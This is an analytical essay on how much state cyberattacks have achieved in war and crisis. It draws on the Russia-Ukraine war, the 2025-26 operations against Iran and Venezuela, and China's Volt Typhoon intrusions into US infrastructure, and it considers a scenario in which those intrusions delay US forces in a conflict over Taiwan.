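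They also disagreed about secrecy. Healey wanted to add it as a fourth quantity that attackers trade off against the others, making the trilemma a "quadrilemma". He pointed to the Chinese group Hafnium, which broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange email servers and seemed to care little about being noticed. Maschmeyer treats secrecy as a requirement for every operation until it produces its effect. In his account, Hafnium began with a few targets and expanded only after a security company had exposed it, and Microsoft soon released a patch.

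Much of this is a dispute over labels, but the Hafnium case is still useful. Hafnium could expand very quickly once it had little secrecy left to protect. On the day of a single large attack, an attacker would also no longer need to stay hidden. However, Hafnium was stealing information, and doing lasting damage to thousands of different organisations would be harder.

Healey's best objection concerns what he calls "one-to-multitude" attacks, which reach many victims through one shared weakness. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had tampered with software from SolarWinds, an American company. This gave the spies access to about 18,000 organisations, of which they exploited more than a hundred. Healey also noted that NotPetya and the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat, probably Russia's most effective cyberattacks on Ukraine, worked the same way.

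Maschmeyer replied that a larger attack is not necessarily more useful, because the attacker is more likely to lose control as the number of victims grows. He asked what a state would gain by, say, shutting down the internet, which it also needs. His reply is strong for NotPetya but less persuasive for SolarWinds, where the spies had access to thousands of networks and still chose carefully among them. Maschmeyer excludes SolarWinds because his theory covers disruption and damage, not espionage. But access gained for spying can also be used for sabotage, so SolarWinds shows that a patient attacker can sometimes combine wide reach with a fair amount of control.

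### One conflict and one attacker

Maschmeyer chose Ukraine because he expected the trilemma to be weakest there. Russia is a leading cyber power with a high tolerance for risk. Its hackers knew the language, Ukrainian industry used a lot of Russian technology, and Sandworm had years to learn from its mistakes. He reasoned that if Russia could not overcome the trilemma there, other states would probably struggle too.

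This is a sensible way to choose a single case, but all five operations probably came from Russian military intelligence, and Sandworm carried out four of them. Some of the failures look like the habits of one organisation. A more careful group might have noticed the election commission's backups, or got the network addresses right in the 2016 grid attack. Stuxnet came from different attackers and does fit the theory, since it was precise, destructive and very slow. But two attackers are still a small sample, and Maschmeyer himself calls for research on more countries and more cases.

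Maschmeyer's five cases also did not test his prediction that an attacker who works faster will lose both intensity and control. The war that began in 2022 offers some evidence for it. Sandworm's attempt to attack the grid that April failed, and Maschmeyer blamed the hackers for reusing old code without enough preparation. The attack that cut power in October was quicker and narrower, which also fits the prediction, at least on intensity.

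Even if further cases support Maschmeyer, the trilemma is only a tendency. An attacker who gains speed, destructive power or precision tends to lose some of the other two, but one with more skilled people, better tools or longer experience of a target could improve all three at once. Maschmeyer allows for this with the phrase "all else equal". He expects the trade-offs to survive new technology, including AI, though he accepts that it might change how severe they are. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect difficulties, but it does not establish how much damage the best possible attacker could do.

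Maschmeyer's case against cyber operations also depends on which of speed, intensity and control the attacker can give up. It is strongest when a government is caught in a sudden crisis and needs speed. But a government planning a surprise attack can choose its own date and spend years preparing. He grants that slow operations, which aim for both intensity and control, have the best chance of achieving something important, but he argues that the victim will probably find the intruders before they are ready. For a cyber Pearl Harbor, they would have to stay hidden in many networks at once while the owners kept replacing machines and updating software.

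## What have cyberattacks contributed to wars?

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, asked what intruders would gain even if they stayed hidden in all their targets' networks and their attack worked. He thought that people who warn of a cyber Pearl Harbor infer what an attacker will do from what it could do. Pedestrians cross in front of a waiting car without worrying, even though the driver could kill them, because the driver has no reason to hurt them.

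States use force to make an enemy change its behaviour or to take something from it. Gartzke argued that cyberattacks are poor at both, because they cannot occupy land and engineers can usually repair the damage quickly. The damage is useful only if the attacker exploits it before it is repaired. For example, an army that cannot communicate or resupply is easier to defeat, but the attacker still needs troops to defeat it.

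Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to weaken the American fleet for long enough to seize the oilfields of Southeast Asia, fortify its conquests and negotiate a peace. Gartzke imagines the Japanese planes carrying bombs that disabled ships for hours, days or perhaps weeks without sinking them. Japan would then have started a war with the United States while hardly weakening the navy it had to fight. Such a raid would have made sense only if Japan could invade the American mainland straight afterwards, which it had no plans to do. In Gartzke's view, a country that launches a large cyberattack with no army ready to follow it is in the same position.

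Gartzke predicted that cyberattacks would mostly help countries that are already strong. These countries have the forces to exploit a few hours of confusion, and their victims are often too weak to hit back. His clearest example was Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia, when attacks on Georgian networks accompanied the troops. The prediction has held up fairly well, as the most useful cyber operations reported in 2026 were American and Israeli ones against Iran and Venezuela.

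Gartzke's argument depends on the damage being temporary. He made an exception for attacks that permanently weaken an enemy, but he did not expect to see them. If hackers destroyed transformers across a country, that country would be weaker for months whether or not an army followed.

### Why cyber threats coerce poorly

A government might also give in to avoid the next attack if it believed one was coming. Gartzke imagines a foreign power that can switch off another country's military radios at will and threatens to do so. The threatened country has good reason to suspect a bluff. The foreign power could prove its claim, but the proof would help the other country find the flaw and fix it. He contrasts this with American stealth aircraft, which remained just as dangerous after the United States revealed them, because other countries were slow to find a way to detect them.

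Proving that a cyber threat is real can weaken it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attack would cost the victim $10 billion and giving in would cost it $3 billion. If the victim sees only a 20 per cent chance that the threat is real, it expects to lose $2 billion by refusing, so it refuses. If the attacker then proves it has access to the victim's networks, the victim believes the threat but searches those networks, which cuts the attack's chance of success to 10 per cent. The expected cost of refusing falls to $1 billion.

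An anonymous attacker also cannot assure the victim that giving in will end the attacks, and one who gives its name invites retaliation.

In June 2019 The New York Times reported that American hackers had planted code in the Russian power grid, partly as a warning not to interfere in American elections. *What a U.S. Operation in Russia Shows About the Limits of Coercion* (Jensen, 2019) points out that access to a grid does not prove a willingness to use it. Russia could reasonably doubt that Washington would black out a nuclear-armed country over election meddling. Once Russia knew about the code, it could also look for it, and the United States might lose a source of intelligence as well as a weapon. China, Iran and North Korea use similar equipment, so they could learn from the American methods too.

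An attacker with a record of successful attacks can make believable threats without revealing its next exploit. Sandworm had blacked out parts of Ukraine twice by the end of 2016, so Ukrainians had good reason to think it could do so again. But those blackouts had lasted only hours, so the threat of another was not frightening, and Ukraine made no concessions.

War games suggest that cyberattacks also provoke less escalation than many people feared. Jensen summarised several experiments and simulations in which the players, some of them national security experts, seldom escalated in response to cyberattacks alone. In games about attacks on infrastructure, players hesitated to escalate when a cyber incident might do significant economic damage, and they struggled to coordinate the government's response with that of private companies. Jensen suggests that one reason for this restraint is that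 politicians can hide a cyberattack for a while and avoid public pressure to respond.

Players who won't escalate over a cyberattack probably don't find it very alarming, which suggests that cyberattacks are a poor way to extract concessions. The games are weaker evidence about a cyber Pearl Harbor, because their players knew that nobody would die, and few leaders would treat an attack that killed thousands as mere hacking. Jensen also cites studies in which cyber operations compelled a rival to act, but only in combination with other kinds of pressure.

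### Hackers and soldiers in eastern Ukraine

*Invisible Digital Front* (2017), by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, was the first statistical test of whether cyberattacks affect fighting. It covers the war that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014 between the government and Russian-backed rebels. Kostyuk and Zhukov recorded 1,841 cyberattacks from August 2013 to February 2016, using news reports, hackers' own claims and a security company's data on unusual internet traffic. They also recorded 26,289 violent events, each reported by more than one of 17 Ukrainian, Russian, rebel and international sources.

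They turned these records into four daily counts: violence by government forces, violence by rebels, cyberattacks by the pro-Ukrainian side and cyberattacks by the pro-Russian side. They then estimated how well the recent past of all four predicted each of them, with a standard method called vector autoregression:

Y(t) = B₁Y(t−1) + … + BₚY(t−p) + GX(t) + μ₀ + μ₁t + e(t)

Here Y(t) is the list of four counts on day t, and the B terms measure how much each count on earlier days helps predict each count on day t. X(t) marks elections, ceasefires and holidays, μ₀ + μ₁t allows for a steady trend, and e(t) is the unexplained remainder. If pro-Russian cyberattacks had made Ukrainian forces fight less, a rise in those attacks would have predicted a fall in government violence over the following days.

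Government and rebel forces clearly responded to each other's attacks. Government violence rose after a surge in rebel attacks and peaked about two days later, while the rebels answered government attacks at once. Over 30 days, surges in government operations accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in rebel violence, and surges in rebel attacks for 7 per cent of the variation in government violence. No kind of cyberattack accounted for more than 2 per cent, and Kostyuk and Zhukov could not distinguish that effect from chance. The hackers on the two sides did not even respond to each other. Data from Syria's civil war, covering 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence, gave similar results.

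This is good evidence about the attacks that were common in those wars, which mostly blocked or defaced websites, but weaker evidence about sophisticated operations, because there were so few. Kostyuk and Zhukov also could not place the cyberattacks on a map, so they used national totals, which might conceal an effect in one town. And they looked for changes in the amount of violence. They mention malware that collected location data from the phones of Ukrainian artillery troops. Such data could help the other side's gunners hit more of those troops without changing the number of clashes, and the study would not detect that effect.

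Kostyuk and Zhukov concluded only that cyberattacks were not "yet" effective. They compared them with aircraft in the First World War, which armies used for reconnaissance before they learned to shape battles with them. Coordination was poor on the Ukrainian side. Eugene Dokukin, who led a group of volunteer hackers, told Kostyuk and Zhukov that he regularly passed footage from hacked security cameras to Ukraine's security service, the SBU, but could not get it to work with him.

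### The invasion of 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was a better test, because a leading cyber power was fighting a large war and could choose when to start. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's army was one of the network's customers. The hackers broke into the network's management system and sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems, but the satellite was not harmed.

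The Viasat attack disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept generating electricity. Viasat stabilised the network within days, but many customers stayed offline until they received new modems. The company had shipped almost 30,000 by the end of March.

The military effect of the Viasat attack is still uncertain. Victor Zhora, a senior official at Ukraine's cyber defence agency, said in March 2022 that Ukraine had suffered a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later said that people had misunderstood him, and that the army relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite network as a backup. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Jon Bateman concluded that radio jamming gave Russian forces an advantage in the battle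 for Kyiv. He thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the Viasat attack had disrupted front-line communications further. Ukraine held Kyiv, and within days of the attack it began receiving terminals for Starlink, another satellite network.

Russian hackers also released wipers before and during the invasion. Microsoft, which was helping to defend Ukrainian networks, counted nearly 40 attacks between 23 February and 8 April 2022 that together destroyed files on hundreds of computers in dozens of organisations. Bateman judged that the first wave may have added to the general chaos, but that later Russian cyberattacks did negligible damage. He also noted that the leading histories of the war hardly mention cyber operations.

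The largest disruption came on 12 December 2023, almost two years into the war. Hackers wrecked the internal systems of Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest mobile operator, and cut off its roughly 24 million subscribers, more than half the country's population. Some air-raid warning systems and payment terminals also stopped working. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at the SBU, said the hackers had been inside the network since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. He blamed Sandworm. Kyivstar began restoring service within a day or so and had finished by 20 December.

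The hackers had spent at least seven months inside the company's systems and caused about a week of disruption. Vitiuk said the attack had little effect on the armed forces, which did not depend on commercial phone networks. He had a reason to play down the harm, but there is no sign that Russia gained ground because of the attack. Many civilians restored their phone service by buying SIM cards from other operators.

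The attack on the phone company Kyivstar comes closer to the imagined cyber Pearl Harbor than any other known cyberattack on Ukraine. It cut off phone service to half the country during the war. Russia had troops in Ukraine who could have exploited the outage, but it is not known to have coordinated any offensive with the attack.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The American and Israeli campaigns against Iran were better coordinated. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has acknowledged that Cyber Command took part in the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, where it reportedly helped blind Iranian air defences. Caine said Cyber Command and Space Command were among the "first movers" when the second war began on 28 February 2026, according to Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). He said they had disrupted communications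 and sensors and left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively".

No outsider has been able to check this. An editor's note to Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, calls cyber operations one of the hardest parts of the war to observe. Caine's last claim was also too strong, because Iran soon struck American bases in Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, as RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* notes. Official figures are of little help because they are not clearly defined. The head of Cyber Command told Congress that it had carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before, but he did not explain what counted as a mission, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026).

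*The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarises a Financial Times account of how Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war. Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and had penetrated its mobile phone networks. One camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked at Khamenei's compound. Israeli intelligence used this information to confirm that he would be meeting his officials that Saturday morning. Hackers also disrupted phone service near the compound so that nobody could warn his guards. The sources were unnamed Israelis, who had reason to boast, but Khamenei's death shows that the attackers had good intelligence, whoever gathered it.

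If the report is accurate, this may be the most valuable help hackers have ever given an army. The operation took years of work and also depended on human spies and intercepted communications, and it was a bomb that killed Iran's supreme leader. Iran did not surrender even after his death.

The advantage faded quickly. Israeli sources said that hacked cameras become less useful once a war begins, because the people they track go into bunkers and abandon their routines. About four hours after the attack started, Iran shut down the internet nationwide. Uren doubts that the government did this only to keep hackers out, since it usually does the same during protests. But he suggests that what hackers can do in a war may be limited, because the more successful they are, the more likely the victim is to disconnect its networks. Disconnection also hurts the victim, and it would do more harm to a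 richer country that does more of its business online.

Other operations targeted morale. Hackers sent messages through BadeSaba, a popular Iranian prayer app, urging soldiers to lay down their weapons. They also put anti-government messages on the front page of the state news agency, according to CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*. It is unclear whether any soldiers obeyed. Uren thinks the app was probably more valuable for spying, since it asks for users' locations.

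Iran's hackers achieved less. In March 2026, attackers linked to its intelligence ministry hit Stryker, an American medical equipment company. The Soufan Center's *Cyber Operations as Iran's Asymmetric Leverage* (2026) treats this as proof that Iran could still do harm far from the battlefield. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* judged that such attacks were unlikely to change the course of the war, and that Iran valued them largely as symbols. By October, Lawson was calling cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses. Gartzke would have predicted this for the weaker side. But hacking takes few resources to continue, and American officials still expected Iran's hackers to carry on after Washington and Tehran reached a preliminary deal in June (DiMolfetta 2026, *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say*).

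### Caracas, January 2026

Accounts of the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro disagree about how much hackers contributed. After President Trump hinted that the United States had turned off the lights, unnamed officials told The New York Times that American hackers had cut the power in Caracas and could restore it within minutes. They also said cyberattacks had interfered with air defence radar. According to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, the outage was short for most residents but lasted up to 36 hours in some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was staying.

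Several outside experts who watched videos of the damaged substations were more sceptical and told Brumfield that the gunfire and explosions could account for the outages without any hacking. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, said that her colleagues in the country had seen no widespread blackout and that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours. Both explanations could be partly right if hackers briefly switched off some lines and weapons then destroyed equipment near the base. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, described such a plan and guessed that the cyber part took months to prepare and the physical part took days.

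According to RUSI, the American raid in Venezuela did not depend on the blackout. American forces had to disable the air defences, but they could have done so with jamming aircraft or bombs. Venezuela's grid was also in such poor condition that a fault could easily be mistaken for an attack. In 2019 Maduro blamed an American cyberattack for a huge blackout that most experts attributed to neglect.

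Officials have since claimed more credit for spying than for sabotage. In September 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that cyber operations had produced the "flawless intelligence picture" that let soldiers seize Maduro within four minutes of landing (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*). Ellis was promoting a unit that the agency had recently expanded, and outsiders cannot confirm his account. But it resembles the reports from Tehran, where hackers also seem to have helped most by locating one man.

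### Why did Russia's cyberattacks achieve so little?

An article republished by Small Wars Journal (2026) found no meaningful battlefield effect from cyberattacks in the wars between Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Hamas, and Israel and Iran, up to the end of 2025. Ukraine is the most puzzling case, because Russia's hackers had practised there for years and people expected much of them.

One explanation for the limited effect of Russia's cyberattacks during its invasion of Ukraine is that Ukraine defended itself well. It had learned from earlier attacks, moved government data to servers abroad, and received help from Western governments and companies such as Microsoft. Another is that Russia planned badly. It expected to win within days, so it had little reason to wreck networks it hoped to take over, and it may not have told its own hackers about the invasion in advance. A third is that hacking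 is a poor way to do lasting damage. Maschmeyer had argued before the invasion that cyber operations were mostly irrelevant to the military side of the conflict. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he compared the perfect cyberattack to juggling three balls while sprinting a hundred metres, which is possible in theory but hardly anyone could do. He added that even the successful NotPetya attack had a drawback, because Western countries responded with sanctions.

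Kostyuk and Gartzke suggested further reasons why Russia made little use of hacking to support its troops in Ukraine. Commanders may have thought it ineffective or found it hard to combine with other operations, and military targets may not have been connected to the internet. In *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022), they write that hackers could in principle help an army, for example by disabling early-warning radar or flooding the enemy's phones with calls, but that Russia's digital campaign was aimed mainly at ordinary Ukrainians.

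If good defences limited the damage, Ukraine and its helpers should have records of many serious attacks that they stopped, and the same hackers should do much worse damage to careless victims. The failed attack on the grid in April 2022 is one example of an attack they stopped, but the defenders have published only part of what they know, and they like to advertise their successes. Hackers exploited poor security at energy sites in Poland without causing a blackout, which is evidence that good defences are not the whole explanation.

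If bad planning explains the weak results of Russia's early cyberattacks, the results should have improved once Russia had settled into a long war, and they did improve a little. A cyberattack cut power on the first day of a missile campaign in October 2022, and the Kyivstar attack was far larger than anything attempted in the first weeks of the war. Neither produced a known military gain. Russian orders from the period would show what commanders asked their hackers to do and whether the hackers knew the army's plans.

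The limits inherent in hacking should appear even when a skilled attacker plans well and the victim is weak. The operations against Iran and Venezuela come closest to meeting those conditions. Months or years of preparation produced a few hours of advantage, which is consistent with such limits, but the Americans and Israelis had bombers and soldiers ready and may not have wanted a longer one. A clearer test would be for a skilled state to try to disable a poorly defended country for weeks without bombing it, but no state is known to have tried this.

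On present evidence, the limits of hacking best explain why the damage was so brief, since this was true of several different attackers. Good defence and poor planning better explain why so few Russian attacks achieved anything at all. None of these fully explains the Kyivstar attack, in which the hackers succeeded completely but the army apparently kept working because it used other networks. Ukraine's forces have since come to depend heavily on Starlink, another commercial network. In July 2025, a software fault took Starlink down around the world for about two and a half hours, and Ukraine's drone commander reported that it had failed along the entire front.

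## What can intrusions planted in advance achieve in a crisis?

Sandworm spent at least seven months inside Kyivstar's systems before it wrecked them. A government caught in a sudden crisis does not have that long, so if it wants to be able to launch cyberattacks, its hackers have to enter the right networks beforehand. Specialists call this hidden access, gained in peacetime and kept for a later crisis, a pre-positioned intrusion. It relaxes Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed and the other qualities of an attack, because most of the slow work is finished before anyone gives the order. But the hackers have to stay hidden until then.

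The best-documented intrusions of this kind are those of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. It has spent years in the networks of American power, water, transport and communications companies, but nobody has reported that it switched anything off.

### How to stay for five years

Security software searches for malware, so using it is risky for an intruder who wants to stay in a network. Volt Typhoon uses very little. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory, describes the group's usual method. CISA, the American agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure from hackers, wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies. The hackers first study an organisation and its technical staff. They enter through a flaw in internet-facing equipment,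 such as a firewall, then steal an administrator's password and log in as that person.

From then on the hackers use tools already on the victim's systems, as Sandworm did in 2022. Real administrators use the same tools every day, so this activity is unlikely to trigger an alarm. In some cases the hackers may also have avoided logging in outside office hours. They delete selected records of their activity and hide their location by connecting through hijacked home and small-office routers.

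Stolen passwords stop working when people change them, so the hackers come back for new ones. At one organisation they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, and at another they copied it twice in nine months. Otherwise they did little except explore the networks. They had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

### What the advisories found

Microsoft and the allied governments made the group public in May 2023. Microsoft's *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* reported intrusions since mid-2021 in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Guam is an American island in the western Pacific with large air and naval bases that any defence of Taiwan would rely on heavily. Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and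 Asia in a future crisis.

By February 2024 the American agencies had concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in several industries. They had confirmed intrusions mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in American territories. Spectrum News (2023), citing the Washington Post, reported that the targets included a water utility in Hawaii, a West Coast port, a pipeline and the Texas power grid. Canada's cyber agency thought Canada was in less direct danger but would probably suffer from an attack on the United States, because the two countries' infrastructure is connected.

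No one has published a Chinese order or plan, so the agencies inferred the purpose from the hackers' behaviour. Tim Haugh, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command until April 2025, argued in CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says* that a small utility has no trade secrets or intelligence worth stealing, so access to it is useful only in a crisis or a conflict. His argument is persuasive but not conclusive, since CISA notes that some of the small victims serve larger organisations, and a spy might want them as a way in. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, still describe the case as an espionage campaign, although they also report the assessment that the hackers were preparing for disruption. The better evidence is that the hackers took diagrams of control systems, protective relays and switchgear from one victim, which a saboteur would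 need more than almost anyone else.

China denies hacking American infrastructure. Its officials usually blame a criminal group or accuse the United States of the same, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. But in April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had come close to admitting it at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Paganini (2025), in *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*, quotes the Journal's account, in which Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. heise online's *Volt Typhoon* adds that he spoke after the Americans had explained that such intrusions could count as an act of war.

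Wang did not say that China was responsible. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the Journal's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". The Journal's sources were American officials who took the remarks as a warning about Taiwan. The story is therefore weak evidence of a confession, but it is consistent with the purpose that the agencies had already inferred for the intrusions.

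### A town of 10,000 people

On a Friday in November 2023, a man who said he was from the FBI called Nick Lawler, who runs the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. He told Lawler that Chinese hackers had broken into the utility's network and asked him to click on a link. Lawler thought it was a scam, according to the American Public Power Association, and still had doubts after calling the local FBI office himself. Federal agents arrived on Monday. Littleton was one of about 200 victims the government had identified.

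The hackers had entered through a firewall with a flaw that had been publicly known for about a year, and they went unnoticed for more than 300 days, according to MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*. With Lawler's permission, investigators left them in place for a while and watched what they did.

Accounts differ on how close the intruders came to the pumps. MITRE, an American research organisation, says the utility kept them out of its OT by separating it from the office network. Dragos, the security company that helped remove them, found them "close to" the OT and lists the mixing of office and OT traffic among the utility's problems. Dragos was advertising its product, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but neither organisation reports that the hackers controlled anything. CBS reported that they could have poisoned the water if they had gained control,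 but they did not gain it, and they would also have had to defeat any limits and alarms at the treatment plant.

### From office computers to pumps

Most of the access that officials have confirmed is to office networks, and Sandworm needed months in Ukraine to get from such networks to causing a blackout. Counting every Volt Typhoon victim as a system that China could shut down at will would greatly overstate China's capability.

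Still, CISA confirmed one case in which Volt Typhoon reached a control system and was in a position to reach another. At a water utility, the group spent nine months working its way to a server next to the OT. The server held saved connections to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation, which the hackers could potentially have used. CISA did not name the utility, but its description resembles the Littleton case, so the two may be the same.

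In the most worrying report, Dragos (2026) found that a group overlapping with Volt Typhoon had entered American pipeline operations in 2025 through the cellular devices that connect remote equipment. The group then reached engineering workstations, the computers staff use to configure the machinery, where it copied settings and alarm data and investigated which conditions would make the process shut down. Industrial plants shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range, so an attacker who can imitate a dangerous reading may be able to stop a pipeline without breaking anything. But a pipeline that has stopped safely is intact, and its owner can restart it once the staff trust their instruments again.

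An attack on office computers can also stop physical operations indirectly. In May 2021 criminals encrypted office systems at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution for about five days, and petrol stations across the south-east ran dry. China might get a similar result from some of its access to office systems, but it could not count on this because the victim would decide whether to shut down.

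Suspected Iranian hackers have apparently gone further than Volt Typhoon at some American water utilities. A summary of a 60 Minutes report reposted by Gondola describes attacks in at least a dozen states, with the intruders gaining remote access to pumps, valves and water pressure in several of them. Some utilities lost remote control and switched to manual operation, as the Ukrainian power companies had done, and the water stayed safe.

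### The campaign in 2026

Volt Typhoon's campaign continued after it was exposed. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department took apart the botnet of old routers the group had been hiding behind. The hackers then relied more on another system, which researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen call Silent Train. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, Kapko (2026) reports that the hackers link several hijacked devices into a chain, connect to a victim through it for about four hours on average, then clean up and take the chain apart. They can build a new one from different devices in under two minutes. Michael Horka, who led the research, said the system was hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down".

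Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including organisations in water, energy, rail, aviation, shipping and the emergency services. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that Energy Department facilities had also been affected. But Silent Train hides the route to a victim, so the number of victims shows how widely the group has broken in, not how many pumps or breakers it could control.

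In August 2026, American authorities disrupted another long-running Chinese operation that used hijacked devices against infrastructure and federal agencies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). But in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude that such actions have interrupted individual campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity. Silent Train supports their conclusion, since the group rebuilt its cover after losing a botnet.

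Other states may be preparing intrusions too. Dragos saw a group that works with Sandworm scanning American industrial devices from March to July 2025. A year earlier, Lorna Mahlock, then head of Cyber Command's national mission force, had predicted that others would imitate Volt Typhoon (Demarest, 2024, *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF’s Mahlock says*).

### A few days' delay over Taiwan

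China might be able to take Taiwan without defeating the United States, by finishing before enough American forces arrived. Many of those forces would start their journey on civilian railways and leave through civilian ports and airports. In *Military Mobility Depends on Secure Critical Infrastructure*, Fixler, Montgomery and Lane judge the cybersecurity of this transport system insufficient. Montgomery said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Civilian Cyber Vulnerabilities Threaten Pacific Deployment Plans* that Volt Typhoon's intrusions were "operational preparation of the battlefield".

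In this scenario, the hackers disable the software a port uses to track its containers, interfere with rail traffic, and cut power and water in the towns around a few large bases, but leave military networks alone. Guam also loses some of its communications. Each problem is repairable, but commanders lose days finding other routes while the invasion fleet crosses the strait. The government also has to deal with frightened people at home, which Haugh thinks is part of the purpose.

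The Army tested a version of this in an exercise called Jack Voltaic 3.0. The Army Cyber Institute wanted to know whether two port cities, Charleston and Savannah, could keep troops moving during a cyberattack on their infrastructure, according to the exercise report, *Jack Voltaic 3.0*. On two days in September 2020, local organisations received invented incidents by email and discussed how they would respond. The main finding was that a sophisticated adversary can delay a deployment without directly targeting military networks, according to a summary published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Colonel Andrew Hall, the institute's director, told ExecutiveGov that a delay of "a couple of days" might be enough to turn the tide of an operation in Europe.

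The exercise showed who depended on whom, but it could not measure how long a delay would last, because the organisers wrote the attacks and nobody had to carry them out. Real incidents at ports are a better guide to duration. In July 2023 ransomware stopped container traffic at Nagoya, Japan's busiest port, for about two and a half days. That November the port operator DP World disconnected its Australian systems after finding an intruder. This closed its terminals, which handle about 40 per cent of the country's container trade, for three days. Criminals have already shown that a delay of days is realistic, and a state that had prepared for years and attacked repeatedly might cause a longer one.

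The value of those days depends on how close the two sides' timetables are. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that American reinforcements need 20 days to arrive and that a Chinese landing needs between 10 and 40 days to succeed, with every duration in that range equally likely. China then has a one in three chance of succeeding before the reinforcements arrive. Delaying them by three days raises this to 43 per cent, and delaying them by ten days raises it to 67 per cent. A Chinese planner could reasonably think that this improvement justifies years of hacking.

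Delay at American ports might matter less than this suggests, because the forces most useful in the first weeks would not pass through them. In war games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies published in 2023, submarines, long-range bombers and aircraft based in Japan did much of the damage to the invasion fleet. Ships and trains would matter more for moving ammunition and fuel, and in a longer war. American defences are still poorly organised. The Pentagon has identified the ports, rail corridors and airports it cannot do without, but The Cipher Brief (2026) reports that the people who would have to protect them together have not worked out how to do so, and that many will first meet in an emergency.

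### The planner's gamble

Before relying on these intrusions, a Chinese commander would have to know which of them still worked. Companies replace firewalls, change passwords and rearrange their networks, as Littleton did after its break-in. The hackers' repeated password thefts show that they can keep their access, but only by continuing to work at it. Under Axelrod and Iliev's model, it would still make sense to save such access for a war.

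When an intrusion is discovered, the attacker can lose more than access to one network. The victim learns what the attacker is interested in, and CISA's advisory gave every other utility instructions for finding the same intruders. Sometimes the attacker doesn't know it has been discovered. The hackers in Littleton kept working while federal investigators watched them, so a planner in Beijing could have counted on access that was already compromised. An attacker can allow for such losses by breaking into more networks than it needs, but staying hidden in many networks at once is even harder.

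The hackers also cannot rehearse the attack. They can study a pipeline's alarms, but they cannot shut the pipeline down as a test without being detected. They know even less about whether a blackout in one town would delay a brigade, since the army might have generators or take another road. In its 2023 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon gave a modest estimate of China's ability, warning of "localized, temporary disruptions" to infrastructure, according to The Cipher Brief, although it also said that China considers cyberattacks especially effective against militarily stronger opponents.

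Timing is perhaps the hardest problem. To delay American forces, the attack has to come before they leave, when the President may not yet have decided to fight for Taiwan. Cutting off water in Massachusetts would probably push the President towards fighting, much as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war in 1941. China could avoid this risk by waiting until the Americans were committed, but some of the forces it wanted to delay would already be at sea.

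Americans might react the other way and ask why they should go without power for an island on the far side of the Pacific. Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, told CBS that he thinks China hopes for this and wants to be able to threaten chaos, for instance on Wall Street, so that the United States stays out. Nobody can know in advance which reaction would prevail, so attacking American civilians would be a big risk for a Chinese government that would much rather fight Taiwan without US involvement.

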